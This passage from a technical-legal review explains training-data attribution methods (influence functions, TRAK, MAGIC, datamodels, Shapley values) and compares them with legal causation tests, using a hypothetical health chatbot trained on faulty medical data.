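The derivation assumes that training has reached a single best set of parameters. In large neural networks, the loss has many low points, and developers often stop training before the model settles in any of them. The loss also hardly curves in some directions, so dividing by the curvature produces enormous or undefined numbers. The usual remedy, called damping, is to add a small constant to the curvature. Where the curvature is 0.01, a damping constant of 0.1 makes the estimated effect 11 times smaller. Deng and colleagues point out that the accuracy of the estimates depends on this constant, which is hard to choose without knowing the true answer.

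Researchers also usually estimate the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up their individual influences. Suppose the ratings had been 1, 1, 2, 2, 9 and 9, with a mean of 4. Deleting either 9 alone lowers the mean by 1, so the estimate for deleting both is 2, but the actual drop is 2.5. In a large model, examples can also interact in less predictable ways, by duplicating, reinforcing or correcting one another.

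An influence function may measure something other than the leave-one-out effect. According to Deng and colleagues, Bae and others found in 2022 that influence functions in neural networks track the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's other predictions close to what they were. Large models require further changes to make the method fast enough, and Deng and colleagues consider it unclear which of the two effects the result then approximates.

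Another limitation of influence functions, according to *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024), is that they use only the final model and so cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning. This matters when different companies carry out the two stages. If the same false sentence about ibuprofen appeared on a web page and in the purchased dataset, the formula would give both copies the same score, because it does not account for when the model was trained on each copy.

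The method has some theoretical support in deep learning. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proves that the method's estimates can approximate those from differentiating through the training process, even when the loss has many low points. The proof requires long training with suitably shrinking steps, and it leaves out effects along directions in which the loss is flat.

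### Cheaper approximations

The Hessian of a model with 3 billion parameters has 9 billion billion entries, far too many to store or invert. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats each layer of the network separately and approximates its curvature by combining two smaller tables, one for the signals entering the layer and one for the error signals returning from its output. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so its full curvature table would have a trillion entries, while the two smaller tables have a million each. This approximation assumes that the two kinds of signal are roughly independent, which is not strictly true. EK-FAC then corrects the strength of the curvature in each direction.

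In 2023, Grosse and others used EK-FAC to study language models with up to 52 billion parameters. According to Deng and colleagues, Grosse's team left out some parts of the network, including its attention layers, and used word overlap to choose which training passages to score. Word overlap can miss a passage that influenced the model in a more abstract way.

Gradient similarity methods ignore the curvature. A training step on an example moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss on that example. If that movement also makes the output more likely, the gradients for the example and the output line up, and the example receives a high score. The best-known method, TracIn, multiplies each score by the size of the training step and adds up the results over the steps that used the example. In practice, researchers calculate the scores only for a few copies of the model saved during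 training.

TracIn measures what happened when the model trained on an example, which can differ from what removing the example would have changed. Suppose the one-parameter model is now trained in two steps from a rating of 0, each moving the rating halfway towards the next example. A first example of 9 raises the rating to 4.5, and a second example of 1 lowers it to 2.75. TracIn attributes the full 4.5 to the first example. But without that example, the second step would have taken the rating from 0 to 0.5. The first example therefore raised the final rating by only 2.25, because the second step halved its initial effect.

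TRAK keeps the curvature but shrinks the problem. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, approximate the network near its trained parameters by a simple linear model, and then compress each gradient with a random projection, which mixes billions of numbers into some tens of thousands. They also average over several trained models to reduce noise. In simplified form, a training example's score is

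φ(output)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(example) × (1 − p)

Each φ is a compressed gradient, Φ is the table of compressed gradients for all the training examples, and p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer for the training example. The middle term replaces the inverse Hessian. The last factor gives a score close to zero to any example the model has learned almost perfectly. Influence functions tend to do the same, so a faulty pair that the chatbot had memorised could look unimportant.

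### Differentiating through the whole training run

In the two-step example, working backwards through the training steps would have given the correct effect of 2.25. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) does this for neural networks with millions or billions of parameters. It differentiates through the steps that training actually took, so it doesn't need to assume that training reached an optimum.

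The calculation works backwards from the final model, first measuring how the behaviour would respond to a slight change in each parameter. For each example used in the last training step, it then calculates how giving that example a slightly different weight would have changed the parameters and, through them, the behaviour. It also calculates how the behaviour depends on the parameters as they were before that step, then repeats the process for each earlier step back to the start of training. The sum of an example's contributions over all the steps is its exact influence, meaning how the behaviour would respond to a very small change in that example's weight. In the worked example, the first step raised the rating by 4.5 and the second step passed on half of any earlier change, so the effect is 4.5 × 0.5 = 2.25.

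MAGIC calculates influence exactly but only approximates what deletion would do. It assumes that the effect grows in proportion from a tiny change to complete removal, and it adds up the influences of individual examples to predict the effect of removing a group. Ilyas and Engstrom found the predictions nearly perfect when they removed a random 1 per cent of the data, but less accurate when they removed more.

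The training process must also be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and finding a smooth version can take work. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that the validity of the results depends on the training recipe, and that the sensitivity the method carries backwards can grow too large over a full run for the computer to represent. If the software firm had used a procedure that was not smooth, its expert might have to train a second chatbot with a smoother procedure, and the results would then describe a chatbot that the patient never used. Ilyas and Engstrom have a simpler workaround that starts the analysis from the model as it stood after a few hundred training steps, but this excludes the data from those steps.

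With one backward pass, an expert can predict how removing any set of examples would affect only one behaviour. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of passes by running weighted combinations of outputs through the calculation and then estimating the result for each output, but this makes the predictions less accurate. With 50 passes for 500 outputs, the better of the paper's two methods for predicting the effect of removals achieved just under two fifths of MAGIC's score. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) proposes preparing data in advance that could be used to predict how the model would behave if a chosen subset of its training data were removed, much faster than by retraining.

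### Datamodels and Shapley values

Ilyas and other researchers introduced datamodels in 2022, which rely on experiments instead of differentiation. The researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, record how each behaves, and fit a regression that predicts the behaviour from which examples were present. In the simplest version, each example has one coefficient, which is its attribution score, and the prediction is a constant plus the coefficients of the examples present. The regression usually includes a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, because a large dataset has far more examples than there are retrained models.

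The experiment is easier to follow with three whole sources than with thousands of examples. Suppose an expert fine-tunes the health chatbot on every combination of purchased pairs, posts from a health forum and a pharmacist's corrections:

| Sources used | Dangerous answers in 100 (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Pairs | 46 |
| Forum | 40 |
| Corrections | 10 |
| Pairs and forum | 52 |
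| Pairs and corrections | 40 |
| Forum and corrections | 34 |
| All three | 46 |

Removing the pairs from the full set lowers the number of dangerous answers from 46 to 34, so their leave-one-out effect is 12. But adding them when there is no other source raises the number by 36. Much of what the model learns from the pairs is also in the forum posts, so the pairs' effect depends on what other data is present.

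The Shapley value averages over these possibilities. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In attribution, the sources are the players and v(S) is the behaviour of a model trained on the set of sources S. For source i among n sources, the value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of sources in the set. The second bracket is what i adds to that set. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the sources in S come before i. (An exclamation mark means multiplying all the whole numbers up to that one, so 3! is 6.)

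Three sources can arrive in six orders. In two of them the pairs come first and add 36 dangerous answers. They add 12 when only the forum posts come before them, 30 when only the corrections do, and 12 in each of the two orders in which they come last. The average is 138 ÷ 6 = 23. The same calculation for the other sources, and an ordinary regression on all eight results, give:

| Source | Leave-one-out effect | Datamodel coefficient | Shapley value |
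|---|---|---|---|
| Purchased pairs | 12 | 22.5 | 23 |
| Forum posts | 6 | 16.5 | 17 |
| Corrections | −6 | −4.5 | −4 |

To make the columns comparable, each figure is the increase in dangerous answers due to the source's presence.

The Shapley values add up to 36, the whole difference between using no sources and using all three, while the leave-one-out effects add up to only 12. Deng and colleagues list this complete division as one of four properties that only the Shapley value has in combination. The others are that a source that never changes anything receives zero, two sources with identical effects receive equal values, and values for two behaviours can be added.

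Deng and colleagues cite Kwon and Zou's argument that a complete division is often unnecessary because a ranking is enough, for example to find mislabelled data. The Shapley value also gives a lot of weight to models trained on very little data, and these may bear little resemblance to the model a company released.

The datamodel's regression predicts 52 dangerous answers when all three sources are present, but the table shows 46. The prediction is wrong because a sum of fixed coefficients cannot represent the overlap between the pairs and the forum posts. A more flexible regression could represent it, but would usually require retraining more models.

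### When training itself is random

Training twice on the same data usually produces two different models, because the initial parameters and the order of the training examples are random. A difference between a model trained with a dataset and one trained without it may therefore be partly due to chance.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat each training run as a random draw from all the models that the same data could have produced. Distributional attribution estimates how removing an example changes the whole distribution of those models, not just the average. Suppose half of all training runs with the faulty pairs produced a chatbot that answered dangerously 5 per cent of the time, and the other half produced one that did so 35 per cent of the time. If every run without the pairs produced a chatbot that answered dangerously 20 per cent of the time, the average would be the same, even though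 the pairs made a bad chatbot much more likely. In a small regression experiment, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found one data point whose removal moved the average prediction most, and another whose removal made the predictions much more uncertain but barely moved the average.

They also think chance explains some of the reported failures to predict leave-one-out effects. A single example usually changes the distribution so little that random variation hides it. Suppose the rate of dangerous answers varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and one example raises the average by 0.1 points. An expert would need about 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it before the difference was twice its standard error. If a whole dataset raised the average by 10 points, a few runs would be enough.

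Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK can also give inconsistent scores when only the order of the training data changes, according to *f-INE* (2025). The paper proposes a method that estimates two distributions, one with the training example and one without it, and uses a statistical test to decide whether they differ.

Ilyas and Engstrom instead hold the randomness fixed. MAGIC predicts what this run would have produced if it had started from the same parameters and taken the remaining examples in the same order. They call this single-model attribution and regard it as the harder problem, because a perfect solution could be repeated for many random starts and the results averaged, but one run's result cannot be worked out from the average.

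For a single run, the calculated effect of removing training examples depends on what else is held fixed. MAGIC sets the weight of a removed example to zero and leaves its place in the sequence empty. A software firm that had never bought the pairs would probably have filled those places with other data or trained for fewer steps. The distributional approach avoids comparing the runs step by step, but it describes the range of chatbots the firm might have produced rather than the one it did produce.

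### Causes and supporting documents

*DataDignity* ranks documents by how likely they are to be the source of a model's answer, and does not estimate either kind of counterfactual. To test the rankings, the researchers had three language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that do not exist, and trained nine other models further on the articles. They then asked the nine models questions drawn from the articles, so they knew which article contained each answer. They also added "anti-documents", which kept an article's topic and much of its wording but removed or altered the relevant facts. A search based only on resemblance would rank these highly. Their best system placed a supporting document among its first ten results 52.2 per cent of the time on average, against 37.3 per cent for the strongest ordinary search method.

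A result counted as correct if the top ten included either the original article or a version that preserved its facts. This criterion suits an auditor who wants to check where a claim could have come from, but it does not establish which version the model learned from or whether the model would have answered differently without that version.

A document can also influence an output without supporting it. Suppose the purchased dataset contained thousands of confident answers about vitamins, none of which included advice to consult a doctor. Training on them might have led the chatbot to answer the patient's question about ibuprofen without any warning. An influence method could give the vitamin answers high scores, but a search for documents about ibuprofen and blood thinners would probably miss them.

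### Computing costs

Retraining costs rise quickly with the size of the model and its data. The 1.7-billion-parameter model in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* took 790 processor-hours to pretrain, and a 3-billion-parameter model trained on five times as much text took 6,300. The strongest models are far larger. Multiplying the smaller figure gives a rough comparison of the methods:

| Calculation for the 1.7-billion-parameter model | Approximate processor-hours |
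|---|---|
| Retraining once without a chosen source | 790 |
| Leave-one-out effects of 20 sources | 15,800 |
| A datamodel from 300 retrained models | 237,000 |
| Exact Shapley values for 20 sources | 828 million |
| MAGIC, one output | 2,400 to 4,000 |
| MAGIC, 100 outputs | 240,000 to 400,000 |

The Shapley figure is so high because 20 sources form more than a million combinations. Researchers usually sample some of the possible orders in which sources can be added instead, but two identical sources may then receive slightly different values. The figures for MAGIC use Ilyas and Engstrom's finding, from much smaller training runs, that analysing each output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

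Methods that compress gradients need a lot of computation at the start but little for each further output. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) reports processing each training example for a 32-billion-parameter model in about a quarter of a second on one Nvidia B200 processor. Each example took up 115.6 kilobytes, compared with 62.4 gigabytes for an uncompressed gradient. At that rate, the 50,000 purchased pairs would take about three and a half hours and fill 6 gigabytes, excluding some fixed overhead. Fifty million pretraining passages would take about 3,400 processor-hours and 6 terabytes. For a single output, MAGIC can still be faster than other gradient methods. In Ilyas and Engstrom's test on a small image classifier, MAGIC took about 15 minutes, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long.

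All these methods require the training data, and all but those based purely on retraining also require the model's parameters. MAGIC also requires the order of the examples and either saved states or a way to reproduce them. The software firm has or can obtain most of this for its own fine-tuning, but probably not for the large developer's pretraining. If the firm already suspects the 400 faulty pairs, it may not need an attribution method, because it can fine-tune the general model several times with and without them. Attribution is more useful when nobody knows which of the 50,000 pairs to suspect, or when the suspect data went into pretraining, which only the developer could afford to repeat.

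## Where attribution estimates and legal tests agree and part

Most attribution estimates correspond to a question that courts ask about causation, but none of them answers it alone. An attribution estimate is a number, such as 12 fewer dangerous answers in 100, whereas a court has to decide whether a particular harm would have happened without the data. An expert also has to choose which data to remove together, and that choice can reverse the result.

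### Matching quantities to tests

The leave-one-out effect comes closest to the but-for test, because it compares the model as trained with the same model trained without one example or source. For a claim against a dataset provider, the expert removes everything the provider supplied, or only the faulty part if a careful provider would still have sold the rest. Adding up the effects of removing one example at a time is not a substitute, because if the data contains two copies of the same bad advice, removing either one alone may have no effect.

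A fine-tuner contributes a stage of training as well as data. Zhang and colleagues define a stage's effect in a way that answers a but-for question about the fine-tuner. Their estimate of that effect fits the legal test less well, because it adds up the effects of separate updates without accounting for how the updates interact.

*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* counts both removing data and changing its weight as counterfactual training scenarios. Only removal or correction is likely to matter in court, because claimants don't sue over a slight excess in a dataset's weight. Influence functions and MAGIC estimate removal by scaling up the effect of a tiny change in weight.

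| Quantity | Closest legal question |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect of one example | Would the harm have happened but for that example? |
| Effect of removing or correcting a whole source | Would the harm have happened but for that provider's data? |
| Effect of a training stage | Would the harm have happened but for the fine-tuning? |
| Influence function or MAGIC score | The same questions, if the effect grows in proportion to the weight removed |
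| Shapley value | How should the parties divide the loss? |

The Shapley value resembles apportionment because it divides a total among contributors. Courts reach that step only after deciding who is liable.

None of these scores is designed to apply the NESS test. To apply it, an expert has to find a set of data that was sufficient to cause the harm but would not have been sufficient without the disputed data. Such a set may be much smaller than the full training dataset.

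### Five clusters of data

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer if its training data included at least three of five clusters of bad advice, and a safe answer otherwise. All five were present. The effect of adding one cluster depends on how many of the other four are already there:

| Other clusters already present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answer before adding the cluster | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
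| Dangerous answer after adding it | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight in the leave-one-out effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight in the Shapley value | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Weight in the Banzhaf value | 1/16 | 4/16 | 6/16 | 4/16 | 1/16 |

Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, treat all three measures as weighted averages of the same changes. The leave-one-out effect counts only the case in which all the other clusters are present, so here it is 0 for every cluster. The Shapley value gives equal weight to each possible number of other clusters present, which makes it 1/5. The Banzhaf value, a less common alternative, gives equal weight to each possible combination of other clusters, which makes it 3/8.

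If five suppliers provided one cluster each, none of them is a but-for cause, but all five pass the NESS test because each cluster was necessary in a set of three that was just sufficient to produce the harmful behaviour.

In a simple example like this, a supplier passes the NESS test exactly when its Shapley value is above zero. Both require at least one combination in which adding the supplier's data turns a safe answer into a dangerous one. But the rule fails when data can also prevent harm, because positive and negative changes may cancel out. It is also hard to use in practice, since an estimate from a limited number of training runs is rarely exactly zero.

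### How the grouping changes the result

The results change if the same five clusters come from fewer suppliers:

| Clusters supplied | But-for causes | Shapley values | Pass NESS, counted by supplier | Pass NESS, counted by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five suppliers, one each | None | 1/5 each | All | All |
| A three, B one, C one | A | A 1, B 0, C 0 | A | All |
| A two, B two, C one | None | 1/3 each | All | All |

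When A supplies three clusters, the chatbot is dangerous with A's data and safe without it, whether or not B's and C's data is included. A is therefore the only but-for cause and receives the whole Shapley value. B still passes the NESS test if the expert counts each cluster separately, because B's cluster and two of A's form a sufficient set in which B's is necessary. B fails if the expert has to treat A's data as a single unit, because any set that includes A's data is already sufficient without B's.

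With a split of two, two and one, any two suppliers are enough, so the chatbot would still be dangerous if any one of them were removed. C has the same Shapley value as A and B, despite supplying half as much as each. If the expert instead calculated a value for each cluster and added up each supplier's total, A and B would have 2/5 each and C would have 1/5, even though the training data and the chatbot's answer would be the same.

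Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, finds the same dependence in voting. One voter controls 8 votes and another controls 3, and both back the winner. If the model doesn't let voters split their votes, only the voter with 8 is a cause of the victory. If it lets the larger block split 4–4, the other voter's 3 votes would be decisive in that case, so both voters are causes. Halpern does not think there is always one right model, but he sees an advantage in a formal definition that focuses the argument on which model better represents the facts.

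Suppliers may be able to choose how their data is grouped. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, consider two suppliers whose data is valuable only in combination, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If one splits its data between two names and all three parts are necessary, each name receives 1/3, and that supplier's total rises to 2/3. They prove that no payment rule can both give the submitted names their exact Shapley values and stop suppliers from gaining by splitting. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call such splitting a "shell company attack" and propose a group value that resists it.

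These papers are about payment, where providers want a large share, whereas a defendant wants a small one. If A, the only but-for cause, moved its three clusters into three subsidiaries, they would be three of five suppliers, with a combined Shapley value of 3/5. None of them would be a but-for cause. Burnat and Davidson suggest treating copies and near-copies as one unit, but an investigator can't use similarity to detect a split between distinct pieces of data, and needs evidence of who controls the accounts.

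Negligence concerns what a defendant did, so it makes sense to group data by supplier, or by the part of the data that each supplier should have corrected. But when Wright tested whether a small polluter was a cause, he allowed a large contribution to be split, and by that reasoning B is a cause. B's liability would then depend on whether its one cluster is trivial beside A's three.

### Actual causality

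In 2001, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a formal definition of actual causality, which concerns what caused a particular event rather than what usually causes events of that kind. To apply it, an analyst writes equations for how the facts of a case depend on one another, changes the suspected cause, and works out what follows.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives an example in which two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Suzy's throw therefore fails the but-for test, because the bottle would have shattered without it. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, the analyst may hold other facts fixed while removing the suspected cause. If Suzy does not throw and the analyst holds fixed the fact that Billy's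 rock did not hit the bottle, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw was a cause. The same method does not make Billy's throw a cause.

The versions of the definition differ in which facts they let the analyst change. Suppose lightning and an arsonist's match each start a fire that would burn down a forest alone. The 2001 version and its 2005 revision let the analyst imagine that the lightning had not struck, so the match counts as a cause. Halpern's 2015 version lets the analyst hold other facts fixed only as they actually were. Under this version, the match and the lightning together are the cause, and each is "part of a cause". In the five-cluster example with separate suppliers, any three clusters together are a cause, and every cluster is part of one. A lawyer could treat parts of causes as causes, which would match the American rule for merging fires.

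The definition is closely related to the NESS test. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives a formal version of NESS and conditions under which the two agree. Those conditions hold in all of Halpern and Pearl's own examples. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) emphasises that Wright's NESS test also works through chains of causes, so an analyst can apply it link by link. For the health chatbot, those links would run from the data to the model's behaviour, then to the answer and the injury.

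Retraining experiments also cannot always identify the actual cause of an answer. Suppose the chatbot copied its advice about ibuprofen from an outdated clinic leaflet, but faulty training data would have led it to give the same advice if the leaflet had been missing. The faulty data is then like Billy's rock. An expert who tests removing the leaflet, the faulty data, or both will find that the answer remains dangerous unless both are removed. The results would be the same if the leaflet and the data had both shaped the answer, like the two fires in the forest. To tell these cases apart, the expert needs evidence of how the chatbot produced the answer, such as a log showing that it copied the leaflet.

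Exact calculations are feasible only for small problems. In *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) show that their method for finding every actual cause is practical for models with up to 15 variables. The method starts from known equations, but an expert might have to train 32,768 models to find out how 15 data sources combine. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) avoid the exhaustive search by sampling sets of facts to hold fixed and averaging the results. Their method still needs a causal model of the case, and the analyst chooses how much weight to give each set.

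Halpern and Hana Chockler also defined a degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the suspected cause. In the five-cluster example, each of the five suppliers has a degree of 1/3, because the outcome depends on its cluster once two others are removed. The five degrees add up to 5/3. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, use these degrees to investigate accidents involving several AI agents, and caution that they are not shares and need not add up to one. A court would therefore need a further rule to divide damages using them.

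### Flat slopes and small shifts

A score based on a derivative can be close to zero even for a but-for cause. Suppose the chatbot is no longer either safe or dangerous, but becomes more likely to give a dangerous answer as the total weight of bad clusters, t, increases:

Probability of a dangerous answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(t − 2.5)))

With all five clusters, the probability is 99.995 per cent. Removing A's three clusters leaves t = 2 and lowers it to 12 per cent, a fall of 88 percentage points. But the curve is almost flat at t = 5, with a slope of about 0.00018 per cluster, so a method that multiplies the slope by three predicts a fall of only 0.05 points. MAGIC would calculate the slope exactly and still have the same error.

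Urbaniak and colleagues similarly criticise another gradient-based measure of causation for missing the effects of larger changes. In the invented example, an expert could solve the problem by measuring log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of a dangerous answer divided by the probability of a safe one, because the example is designed so that the log-odds fall by 4 for each cluster removed. A real model's behaviour may not change so regularly on any scale, so a low score is weak evidence that a large source made no difference.

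The opposite mistake is to treat any score above zero as proof of causation. Suppose a chatbot always gives its most probable answer, and removing a supplier's data lowers the probability of the dangerous answer from 90 to 80 per cent. The score correctly records an effect, but the patient would have received the same answer without the data.

### Random answers and the probability of causation

Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so an expert can seldom say with certainty that the answer would have been different. The probability of causation is the probability that harm which did occur would not have occurred without the suspected cause. Write p₁ for the probability of a dangerous answer with the disputed data and p₀ for the probability in the comparison, where the data is absent or corrected. The excess-risk formula is

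Probability of causation = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If the health chatbot gives 60 dangerous answers in 100 when trained on the faulty pairs and 5 in 100 when trained on corrected pairs, the formula attributes 55 of the 60 to the errors. The probability that the errors caused any one of the 60 is then 55/60, or about 92 per cent.

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) sets out two conditions for the formula. First, the two groups being compared must not differ in any other way that affects the outcome. A retraining experiment can meet this condition because the expert changes only the data. Second, the suspected cause must never prevent the harm. For the chatbot, this means there must be no occasion on which it would answer safely with the disputed data but dangerously without it.

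If the data sometimes protects people, the same figures give only a range:

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ probability of causation ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

The upper limit reflects how often the comparison model is safe. If it gives safe answers on only 45 occasions in 100, at most 45 of the 60 dangerous answers could have been safe without the disputed data. With the invented figures for the health chatbot, the results are:

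| Comparison with the dataset as sold (60 dangerous answers in 100) | Dangerous answers in 100 | If the data never protects | Without that condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 faulty pairs corrected | 5 | 92% | 92–100% |
| No purchased dataset | 50 | 17% | 17–83% |
| Only the errors a reasonable check would have caught, removed | 55 | 8% | 8–75% |

The comparison with fully corrected data favours the patient under either assumption. The other two ranges include 50 per cent, so those experiments alone do not show whether causation is more likely than not. We can reasonably assume that false statements about ibuprofen never make an answer about ibuprofen safer. The assumption is much less plausible for the whole dataset, because the other 49,600 pairs may have prevented some dangerous answers.

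Random word choice is a further complication. Suppose an expert compares two identical models, each of which answers dangerously 60 per cent of the time, and samples their answers independently. When one gives a dangerous answer, there is a 40 per cent chance that the other will give a safe one, even though no data has changed. To avoid counting this chance difference as causation, the expert has to use the same random choices for both models.

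Du and Chen describe the conditions for repeating such a run exactly, including fixed model parameters and a recorded seed, the number from which software generates its random choices. They use repeated runs and statistics when a commercial service does not allow exact repetition. Even with the same seed, a small change in probabilities can alter an early word and, with it, the rest of the answer. The result for a single answer therefore depends partly on how the software turns random numbers into words.

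An average from an experiment may also be wrong for the person who was harmed. In Tian and Pearl's hypothetical lawsuit, a drug manufacturer has trial data in which 16 of every 1,000 patients given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not given it. The excess-risk formula gives a probability of causation of 12.5 per cent. Outside the trial, half of patients chose to take the drug, and 2 in 1,000 of them died, compared with 28 in 1,000 of those who chose not to take it.

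In the trial, 14 in every 1,000 patients died without the drug. Where patients could choose, deaths among those who declined it also came to 14 per 1,000 of all patients. Those deaths account for all the deaths expected without the drug, so everyone who chose the drug and died would have survived without it. The probability of causation is therefore 100 per cent. Tian and Pearl made up the numbers to illustrate the point, and they ignore sampling error. Similarly, an average over hundreds of test questions for the health chatbot may not apply to the question this patient asked. The expert can reduce that risk by testing the recorded conversation itself.

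### The doubling of risk

The excess-risk formula gives more than 50 per cent whenever p₁ is more than twice p₀. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used this doubling of risk as a threshold for legal responsibility. With the dataset as sold, 60 answers in 100 are dangerous, so the patient would need a comparison figure below 30 to pass that threshold.

Without confounding, the formula gives the lowest possible probability of causation when the suspected cause can also prevent the harm. A doubled risk is therefore enough to make causation more likely than not, but a smaller increase does not prove the opposite. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court case about smoking and lung cancer, makes the same point and recommends weighing the estimate alongside other evidence, including whether the claimant was typical of the people in the study.

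The formula can also fail when an exposure makes harm happen sooner. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls it a common fallacy to confuse the excess fraction with the probability of causation, and notes that courts also count a cause that hastened an event. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example with two exposed people and their unexposed twins. One exposed person dies during the study, and their twin dies later but before it ends. The other pair survives. Each group has one death, so the excess risk is zero, although the exposure hastened the death in the exposed group.

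A test of a chatbot could go wrong in the same way. If patients use it every week, nearly all of them may receive at least one dangerous answer within a year, with or without the faulty data. Comparing how many patients had received one by the end of the year would not show that the faulty data made those answers come sooner.

Courts sometimes impose liability well below the threshold. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), in which exposure to asbestos at work had raised the risk of mesothelioma to only about 1.18 times the background level, which the formula converts to a probability of causation of about 15 per cent. The UK Supreme Court still held the employer responsible because it had materially increased the risk. The faulty medical dataset raises the risk by a similar factor,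 1.2, compared with no dataset, but a claimant could rely on that similarity only if a court extended the special rule for mesothelioma to AI.

### Dividing responsibility between two causes

Luo and colleagues ask how to divide responsibility for lung cancer between smoking and asbestos. They use a Norwegian study in which the risk was 0.12 per cent with neither exposure, 0.95 per cent with smoking alone, 0.67 per cent with asbestos alone and 4.51 per cent with both. For a worker with both exposures, the excess-risk formula gives a probability of causation of 85 per cent for smoking and 79 per cent for asbestos. These figures total 164 per cent because many of the cancers required both exposures, so removing either would have prevented them.

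The method begins by assuming that neither exposure ever prevents cancer. It then considers the possible kinds of worker. Some would develop cancer only with both exposures, some with either, some from only one of them, and some in any event. The analyst decides how to divide responsibility in each kind of case and averages over how likely each kind is. Luo and colleagues compare several rules:

| Rule for dividing responsibility | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
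|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for the exposures that mattered | 51.77% | 45.57% | 2.66% |
| More weight on background causes | 32.55% | 30.07% | 37.38% |
| More weight on smoking | 61.15–62.37% | 35.23–36.45% | 2.39% |
| More weight on workplace asbestos | 40.20–41.42% | 56.19–57.41% | 2.39% |

Some entries are ranges because we cannot calculate exactly how many workers belong to each kind from the four risks alone. The choice of rule matters far more than this uncertainty, since it determines whether smoking or asbestos has the larger share. Luo and colleagues leave that choice to legal and other experts. Their equal-shares rule gives the same figures as calculating Shapley values from the four risks and dividing them by the risk with both exposures.

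The same calculation applies to two sources of training data. In the earlier fine-tuning example, the health chatbot gave 10 dangerous answers in 100 with neither source, 46 with the purchased pairs, 40 with the forum posts and 52 with both. If neither source ever prevents a dangerous answer, the probability of causation is 23 per cent for the pairs, 12 per cent for the forum posts and 81 per cent for the two together.

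Each source can largely replace the other, so the separate figures add up to much less than the combined figure. A patient could prove that the two sources together probably caused the dangerous answer but still fail against each supplier under the but-for test. The equal-shares rule assigns 46 per cent to the pairs, 35 per cent to the forum posts and 19 per cent to the background. Those percentages could help a court divide damages, but they do not show that either source was a but-for cause.

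### Fact or convention

Woydt and colleagues observe that Shapley values measure marginal contributions and do not identify the causes of a particular event. Diehl and Wilson go further and argue that the values depend on choices that nobody can fully justify. An analyst must decide how to score a model's behaviour and what would have happened with very little training data. The second choice may change every contributor's share without affecting the model that a company released.

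A standard regression on 100 variables has no unique solution with fewer than 100 records. Diehl and Wilson consider it defensible for an analyst either to switch to another method for such small datasets or to treat them as worthless. They also found that a widely available software package ignores combinations of fewer than five data points by default, whatever the task.

The three-source example from the previous section shows how much this can matter. Suppose the expert decides that one source alone is too little to fine-tune on, and uses the original model's 10 dangerous answers for all three single-source cases:

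| Source | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value, all models trained | Shapley value, single sources treated as untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchased pairs | 12 | 23 | 16 |
| Forum posts | 6 | 17 | 13 |
| Corrections | −6 | −4 | 7 |

The corrections now appear to make the chatbot more dangerous, although removing them from the full dataset still raises the number of dangerous answers by 6. The leave-one-out effects stay the same because they are calculated without a single-source model. Diehl and Wilson also show that someone can, with little effort, search the defensible choices for one that favours certain contributors. Opposing experts in a lawsuit would each have a reason to do this.

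A defender of Shapley values can reply that each change the calculation averages is a fact about how a model would behave under a stated training procedure. Only the weights are conventional, and courts already divide losses by convention, as in English contribution claims and *Paroline*. This is a good reason for courts to consider Shapley values, among other factors, when they apportion loss, provided the expert discloses the choices behind the calculation and shows how the shares change under reasonable alternatives. The argument does not help a claimant who has yet to prove factual causation, because an average over models that nobody built does not establish what would have happened without one supplier's data.

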